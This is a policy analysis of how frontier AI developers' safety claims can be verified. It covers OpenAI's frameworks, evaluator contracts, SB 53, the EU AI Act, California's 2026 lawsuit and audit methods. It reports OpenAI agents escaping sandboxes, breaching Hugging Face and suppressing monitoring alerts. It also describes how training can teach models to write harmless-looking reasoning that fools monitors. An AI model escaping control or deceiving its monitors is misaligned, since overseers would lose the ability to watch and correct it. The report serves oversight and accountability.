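OpenAI has two safety frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it does not follow the Frontier Governance Framework.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, compared the company's Preparedness Framework with a newer document. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards, whereas the newer document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers models it releases. The newer document also omits the commitment to stop development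 when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

Lawyers tend to remove any promise that a client might fail to keep, so the weaker wording doesn't prove that OpenAI intends to do less. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some work in 2026 when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But outsiders now know that the promises OpenAI could lose money for breaking don't include a firm commitment to outside testing.

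OpenAI has also been slow to update the older framework. It was supposed to review it at least once a year and update it before any model reached a critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI said an update was coming, but by September it had classified Astra as critical for cyberattacks without publishing one.

### Clauses that would make a contract credible

A contract gives at least one outsider the right to enforce a developer's promises. The most useful contract for disclosure is one with a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. A weak agreement can be worse than none, because readers may assume the evaluator saw more than it did.

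The contract should list which models the evaluator may examine, including those used only inside the company, which logs it may read, and which staff it may question in private. A promise of "reasonable access" lets the developer decide what is reasonable. The evaluator also needs the right to report what it asked for and did not get, so that readers can tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full examination or a limited one.

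Even with access, an evaluator will not find a problem it has no reason to look for, so the contract must also require the developer to volunteer bad news. If this duty covers only what "the company" knows, lawyers can argue about whose knowledge counts, because the people who write a company's statements may not know what another team has seen, as may have happened at OpenAI before its first statement on Hugging Face. A stricter clause might require notice within three days after any employee sees a model gain unauthorised network access. The clause should list such events individually, since a duty to report anything "material" again lets the developer decide what to report.

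Unless evaluators have the right to publish their findings, a developer can hire several and release only the most favourable report. In the earlier example, an outside check missed 30% of serious problems, so a pass still left a 7% chance that one existed. If the developer hires three such evaluators and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses an existing problem is about 66%. A favourable report chosen from the three therefore leaves a 14% chance of a serious problem.

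The developer needs time before publication to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Thirty days may be enough, as long as the evaluator can say that the developer removed material and whether that material affects the conclusion. Confidentiality should never prevent the evaluator from speaking to a regulator. The developer should not be able to end the contract because it dislikes a finding, and if the work stops early for any reason, the evaluator should be free to say so. A fixed publication date also helps, because people will notice if no report appears.

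A warranty of accuracy is a promise that a statement is true, with compensation if it is not. A strict warranty covers even honest mistakes, which gives the developer a reason to test carefully before making a claim, but also a reason to say less. A warranty limited to what the developer knew is easier for developers to accept, but it rewards companies that avoid looking for problems. The warranty could instead be strict only for facts within the developer's control, such as which tests it ran and which results it left out. For judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is low, the developer would promise only that it honestly held the view and had disclosed any evidence against it.

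### How much money would have to be at stake

Compensation deters dishonesty only if it is large relative to what the developer gains by being dishonest. NTV reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Suppose that hiding a problem would let it avoid a delay that would cost 1% of that revenue, or $350 million. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $3.5 billion to deter this. If good access raises the chance to one in two, the penalty need only exceed $700 million. The clauses on access and publication therefore deter dishonesty more than a large penalty that the developer seldom expects to pay.

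An evaluator would have trouble claiming even the smaller sum. Courts normally award compensation for the claimant's loss, which for an evaluator might be a few months of wasted work. The parties can agree on a figure in advance, but courts often refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment instead of a fair estimate of loss.

Escrow avoids some of these difficulties. The developer deposits money with a neutral holder, who pays it out if an arbitrator finds that a disclosure was false or omitted something on the agreed list. The money should go to a public fund, because an evaluator that received it would profit from finding fault. A neutral holder can also keep sealed copies of test records from the day the developer produces them. Investigators could open them after an accident to see what the company knew beforehand.

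### Who could sue, and why they may not

In most common-law countries, only the parties to a contract and any third party it was meant to benefit can enforce it. A person harmed by a model usually has no claim under the developer's contract with an evaluator, and neither does a regulator who relied on the evaluator's report.

The evaluator can sue for breach of contract, but it may have little reason to. Suppose it discovers that a developer hid a test result. It has lost $200,000 in wasted work, and it expects another $2 million of work from the same developer over the next few years. Even if it were certain to win and recover its legal costs, it would be giving up $2 million to get back $200,000. It may also lose access to models it cannot study anywhere else. The two sides can instead waive the breach or amend the contract without telling anyone else.

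A contract can make this harder by naming a regulator as a beneficiary with its own right to enforce the disclosure clauses. The parties can also publish those clauses and agree to announce any waiver or amendment. Developers may resist giving a regulator this power, but agreeing would be a strong signal that they intend to disclose honestly.

### Insurance and procurement warranties

Insurers have a better reason than evaluators to challenge a developer, because they pay if something goes wrong. Before agreeing to cover a company, an insurer asks about its risks. If the answers turn out to be false, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy, leaving the developer without cover when it needs it.

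A developer's disclosures to its insurer give the public limited protection, because insurers usually keep them confidential. Insurers also have little reason to ask about losses that the policy excludes or that exceed the maximum payout. An insurer that covers up to $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion. A regulator could still learn something if developers had to publish their policies' exclusions and payout limits.

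A government could also buy models only from developers that warrant that their system cards are accurate and complete, and that agree to correct any errors within a set time. If a card proved false, the government could demand a refund, cancel the contract or exclude the developer from future ones. Every bidder would face the same terms, which partly answers Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. But a government department that depends on a model may be as reluctant to cancel its contract as an evaluator is to sue.

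It is unclear whether any frontier developer has given an insurer or government customer a warranty covering its published safety claims, because most of these contracts are confidential. OpenAI has given a public authority something similar, though on a narrower subject.

### A promise held by a public authority

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan, so they could demand conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither official has to show a personal loss to have standing, and neither depends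 on OpenAI for work.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the conditions, and Delaware's largely match them. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

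Several of the terms would be useful in any disclosure contract. OpenAI asserted that the information it gave California was "true and accurate in all material respects", and California's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having omitted no material facts. When OpenAI must give notice of a major corporate change, an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. California can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's written consent, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes.

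The memorandum, however, requires little safety disclosure. The assurance of accuracy covers what OpenAI said during the review of its restructuring, not the system cards and incident reports it publishes later. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission, but has no similar deadline for reporting that a model has escaped. It must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" in connection with these meetings. An official could argue that this includes serious incidents, but OpenAI could dispute that.

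The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach either. If OpenAI broke a promise, California could ask the court to order it to comply. California also had most of its bargaining power before the restructuring went ahead, because a transaction of that size is hard to reverse.

Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details on how it would protect the foundation's independence.

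There is now some evidence against Weissman's view. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted, or whether anyone told it about the early escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. OpenAI must give California the contract that defines the committee's approval right, but by September 2026 it had not published the relevant wording.

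OpenAI has met at least one condition that outsiders can easily check because it specified a number and a deadline. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board, and it named Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Nobody can judge whether directors ignored shareholders' interests in a safety decision as confidently as they can confirm an appointment.

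California has shown that it is willing to sue OpenAI. Around the end of September 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company over its AI incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could have used without the memorandum. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the incidents and had engaged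 constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint, which presents only one side, alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the handful of incidents that the public knew about in any detail. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even a state attorney general with a signed agreement and quarterly meetings could not get a full list. He would have had a much simpler case to bring if the 2025 memorandum had named the incident records OpenAI must hand over and set a deadline for each.

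## What does the law require developers to disclose, and what does a false statement cost?

A statute can list the records a developer must hand over and set a penalty for withholding or misstating them, which OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California did not do. California and the European Union already have such laws for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million under California's law and 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU's. The laws also differ in whether officials can demand answers to specific questions, which may matter as much as the size of the fine.

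### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A company can therefore weaken its framework as long as it publicly explains the change.

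A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They don't have to use third-party evaluators, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice to thousands of people separately would fall outside the definition.

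Developers send summaries on their internal models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" of their own. The summaries are kept from the public, and an analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists their confidentiality among the late amendments to the bill.

In published documents, developers can black out trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator who later obtains the original can check whether the developer used the redactions to hide a problem.

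### Which incidents count

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, but few incidents qualify. The term covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
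- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how much this definition leaves out. There were no reported injuries and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls. Lawyers could argue about that, because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, not one designed to provoke deception. Many smaller escapes would be even harder to fit into the definition.

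According to the Assembly committee's analysis, part of the gap arose because late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This removed many near misses, the cases a regulator could learn most from before an accident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported that August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

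The public will learn little even about the incidents that qualify. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but the information in it must be anonymised and combined. A customer could read that developers had reported five incidents without learning whether its own supplier was responsible for any of them.

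### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The same section also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the documents the law requires.

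A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might announce that it tested a model and found no sign that it could help build a biological weapon, and this conclusion might later prove wrong. If the tests were sound and the developer reported them honestly, it has a good defence. If half the tests crashed and nobody checked, the developer may have acted in good faith, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable. If the developer concealed a contrary result, it has no defence.

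The reasonableness requirement also discourages companies from keeping the people who write their statements uninformed. A press officer's public assurance that a sandbox has never failed is hard to call reasonable if nobody asked the team that runs it, even if the officer sincerely believes what they said.

A disclosure can fail in four ways: it can be false, true but misleading, incomplete, or late. SB 53's ban deals directly with only the first two. An omission breaks the law only if it makes a statement misleading or leaves out something the developer had to disclose. A late disclosure breaks it only if there was a deadline. The law is therefore weakest on omissions and delays. These made up most of OpenAI's known failures in 2026, which suggests they are where regulation is most needed.

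SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to the Assembly committee, the late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. The law doesn't specify whether a false sentence that appears in ten documents is one violation or ten.

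SB 53 does not require an auditor either. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to inspect a model or demand further records. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under his general powers, but he needs technical staff who know what to ask for. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that his office was expanding its in-house AI expertise.

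### Europe lets officials ask the questions

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much more power to test what a developer tells it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, document their work and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but a company that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Commission in another way.

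The code's safety and security chapter asks developers to send a model report to the Commission's AI Office. In it, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer also describes how it ran each evaluation and provides random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that it can't choose only the most reassuring ones. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary.

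Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

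A company that wants to hide a model's escape can often leave it out of a general report without writing anything false. But because the law also prohibits incomplete answers, a partial list would break it if the Commission asked for every occasion in the past year on which a model reached the internet without permission. Officials still have to think of the question, and they would struggle to prove that a list was incomplete without access to the developer's logs. This is one reason the power to appoint experts matters.

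### New York, Illinois and pending proposals

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they determine that it has happened. Because the deadline depends on that determination, a company that investigates slowly gains time. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements.

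Illinois SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's public statements with its internal records before an accident, while an attorney general usually starts investigating afterwards.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This protection would give developers a reason to submit to outside checks, but it could also protect a careless company that found a lenient certifier. The state's AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would create a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct.

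The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it imposes no duties. Legislators were debating AI regulation in November 2026, and some were proposing mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A federal law could override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule.

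The table compares the main laws that penalize false or misleading statements. It includes California's general consumer protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI.

| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, public documents | Safety framework and a report with each new model | The public | No compulsory auditor; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
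| SB 53, confidential filings | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal models | Office of Emergency Services | The office reviews incident reports | The same |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model report, serious incidents and answers to official requests | European Commission | The Commission, which can test models and appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
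| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and incidents | The public and the state | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing specific, but a company's business statements must not mislead | Customers and the public | The attorney general, by investigation and lawsuit | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant |

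### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. California courts can treat a statement as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone, so good faith protects OpenAI less than it would under SB 53.

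In his complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and had sandboxes secure enough to prevent models from breaking out and causing damage. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that it broke its own internal policies.

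The claim of constant oversight should be the easiest to test, because internal records can show who or what was watching. OpenAI has already weakened its position by admitting, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. It also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which Bonta cites, according to the Associated Press. Whether a sandbox was secure enough is more a matter of judgement, but a claim that it was became harder to defend after an OpenAI team saw models get out in May. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, and much may depend on the company's exact words.

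OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to the account of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and use the same definition, the public knew about at most a third of the reported cases. If OpenAI missed any failures, the public knew about an even smaller share of the true total. But some of the reported cases may have been minor, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

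The public nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its honesty, so a developer that had described every risk accurately could still face such a claim. California argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC.

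OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the breach (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state disputes that OpenAI has been transparent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI also objects to being singled out. The lawsuit targets only OpenAI, but Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

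No court has ruled whether OpenAI broke the law. Bonta discussed the case again in his newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no further filing. The allegations remain one side's account, and OpenAI may be able to show its statements were narrower than Bonta suggests.

Florida had already sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June 2026. The state accuses the company of fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also asks the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. An executive may fear personal liability more than a fine his company can easily afford, unless the company agrees to pay on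 his behalf.

### How the fines compare with revenue

NTV reported that OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, or about $4 million an hour. At that rate, it would earn SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, in 15 minutes and New York's $3 million penalty in 45 minutes. Earning the $10 million limit originally in SB 53 would have taken two and a half hours. The EU's 3% fine would be about $1.05 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

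Suppose again that hiding a problem saves a developer $350 million by avoiding a delay. A $1 million penalty for a single violation wouldn't deter it even if exposure were certain. The state would have to prove 350 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain. A fine of $1.05 billion would deter the developer if the chance of being caught and paying in full were greater than one in three. That is a high chance for a problem that only insiders know about, and regulators often impose less than the maximum.

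The $2,500 penalty, which looks the smallest, applies to each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of one million customers who had received a misleading assurance, again against both defendants, the total could reach $5 billion. Courts have a lot of discretion over the number of violations and the amount for each. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted deceptive communications individually.

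A false statement can also harm a company more than the fine does. A court order could force it to change how it tests models, and customers may leave. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors who lose money because of a false safety claim may be able to sue under securities law. If a company worth $500 billion lost 5% of its value when the truth came out, its shareholders would lose $25 billion. They might recover only a fraction of that, but it could still exceed the penalties in any of the state AI laws.

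### Whether liability makes developers honest or vague

A developer that fears a lawsuit can avoid definite statements as well as false ones. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements encourages AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The reader suspects that saying nothing is safest, especially for someone whose views differ from prevailing opinion.

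Some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI's published framework for complying with SB 53 contains weaker promises about outside testing than its older, voluntary one. American courts also tend to treat general boasts, such as "safety is our highest priority", as too vague to mislead a reasonable person. A specific claim, such as "We monitored every test run around the clock", is more useful to an auditor, but it carries more legal risk for the company because a court can find it false.

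Liability makes a developer's claim of safety more informative if it deters developers with a problem from making that claim more than it deters those without one. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, 800 developers with no problem and 180 with one all said "safe", so a release described that way had an 18% chance of a problem. Suppose half of the 180 switch to vague wording because of a new penalty, and the honest developers change nothing. A definite "safe" now comes from 800 developers with no problem and 90 with one, and the chance of a problem falls to 10%. But if half of the honest developers also switch to vague wording, the numbers are 400 and 90, and the chance is 18% again. Fewer developers would then make definite claims, and those claims would be no more reliable than before the penalty.

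The good-faith exception in SB 53 protects careful developers that turn out to be wrong, so they have less reason to be vague. This works only if developers trust courts to recognise reasonable care. They can't be sure of that until courts have decided some cases, and cautious lawyers may advise silence in the meantime.

SB 53 requires large developers to report certain things, but their reports can still be brief. If a regulation specified the contents of each summary, such as the number of tests run, the number abandoned and every result above a set threshold, a vague summary would be a breach. The EU's power to ask questions has a similar effect, since a vague answer may count as incomplete.

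Liability can also discourage a developer from correcting an earlier statement. NPR notes that California's allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents it reported voluntarily. Another developer might conclude that candid disclosures will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the penalty for a false assurance is $100 million and the chance of exposure is one in ten. Staying quiet then has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $100 million for admitting the error. A developer that cares only about money will correct itself only if the penalty after a voluntary correction is below $10 million, a discount of more than 90%.

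Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might be lenient towards a company that came forward, but the law doesn't guarantee a lower penalty. A developer can amend an incident report when it learns more, which makes it less risky to report early with incomplete information. On 16 September 2026, around the time Bonta's investigation began, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported. Legal pressure may have contributed to that promise. If Bonta's figures are right, though, most of the incidents OpenAI had counted were still not public two months later.

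## What can an outside auditor check, and what must it take on trust?

If Rob Bonta's figures are right, California learned about most of OpenAI's losses of control only by investigating the company afterwards. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have counted them earlier. How much an auditor can confirm depends on which records it sees, how long it has and who chooses the questions. Even with generous access, it has to take some facts on the word of people at the company.

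### The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information. A developer can pass the first check and fail the second if it truthfully reports inadequate testing, such as a single afternoon spent testing a model.

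The proposal rests on eight design principles:

- Auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
- They examine the whole company, including its hardware, its governance and the models it uses only internally.
- They state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using a common scale.
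- They can see model internals, training processes, governance records and the company's use of computing power, and can interview staff, under arrangements that protect secrets.
- They keep their conclusions up to date, and withdraw them when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.
- They are independent experts who disclose their financial ties.
- They choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company has selected, and the company may correct factual errors but not influence conclusions.
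- They report in a standard format, with a full version for the board and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

Keeping audit conclusions up to date matters more in AI than in most industries, because a developer can change a model or the software around it in a day. If an auditor approves a company's monitoring system in March and the company moves half its AI agents to a new platform in April, someone who reads the report in June needs to know that the approval no longer covers those agents.

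### Four levels of assurance

The common scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor should catch a claim contradicted by the system's behaviour, such as an assurance that a model refuses certain requests, but would probably miss something the company had carefully left out. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

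*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the most advanced developers aim to reach the next level, AAL-2, soon. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. The auditor could catch a press statement that internal incident records contradict, but could still miss an incident that staff never recorded.

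AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would take less on trust. At AAL-3, for example, an auditor might compare a company's list of training runs with independent evidence of how much computing power it had used. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. No auditor can do that today, so even a favourable audit leaves some possibility that a determined company has misled the auditor.

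### How much access an evaluator gets

The European Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". The Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level for each term.

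| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
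| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

Time matters as much as access. Some evaluators have received no access before release, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments can last more than 20 working days. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but an evaluator with a month can also design tests for the particular model, find out why some of them failed and run them again.

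Charnock and colleagues argue that more access helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss. More access also takes up the developer's staff time and increases the risk of leaks. Other industries manage similar risks with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of which files a visitor opened.

High access does not guarantee high assurance, because an evaluator with AL3 access could learn a great deal about one model without learning anything about a more capable one that the company uses internally.

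### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer claims that "this model was not trained on its own monitored reasoning". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning even when it acts harmfully. A regulator who relies on the monitoring needs to know if training has weakened it in this way.

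If a developer says it did not train on a model's reasoning, the auditor first has to establish what "trained on" means. The developer may mean that no grader (a program that scores the model's work during training) ever read the reasoning, or only that nobody intended a grader to read it. The model may also have learned from text by an earlier model whose reasoning a grader had scored. The developer could accept the strictest meaning, which is that no grader read the reasoning of this model or of any model whose output it learned from.

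The auditor can question the engineers who ran the training, separately and in writing. If their answers conflict, it knows where to look next. It still has to trust that they are honest and know the answer. Even honest engineers can easily be wrong, because several teams work on training and a programming error could send reasoning to a grader without anyone noticing. The problem is not hypothetical, since Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on reasoning exposed to pressure from grading, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

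**Reading documents.** Design documents and records of code changes show what the engineers planned. Documents written before the audit are better evidence than a summary written for the auditor. The auditor must trust that it has all the relevant documents and that the engineers did what they planned.

Logs can show what text each grader received. The auditor could draw a random sample of training episodes (each one attempt at a task) and read what went to the grader. If an error exposed the reasoning to the grader in 1% of episodes, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the error affected only one episode in 1,000, that chance would fall to 26%, and the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

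The auditor must choose its own sample from a list of every training run. If the listed runs account for only 80% of the computing power the company used for training, the auditor can ask about the other 20%. It must still trust that the logs are complete and that nobody has altered them.

The auditor can give a grader the same answer several times with different reasoning attached. If the scores change by more than they normally vary, the reasoning is probably affecting the grade. The auditor can also restart training from a saved copy of the model and check that the recorded code and data produce roughly the same result. Repeating an entire run could cost as much as the original, so the auditor would have to repeat short stretches chosen at random. It must trust that the developer has supplied the real grader and saved copies, and that the stretches it skipped were no different from those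 it repeated.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, can run agreed code on secret data and certify which code it ran. Charnock and colleagues think both could allow deeper access without exposing secrets, but that both probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. Even then, the auditor would have to trust the enclave's manufacturer and check that the rules match the developer's claim. For example, a proof that one grader never read a model's reasoning would not show that a second grader never read it.

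With a few weeks and current tools, an auditor would probably do best to interview the engineers first, to learn which logs exist, and then spend most of its time on the logs. There it can find mistakes that the engineers don't know they made.

### Written answers about GPT-5

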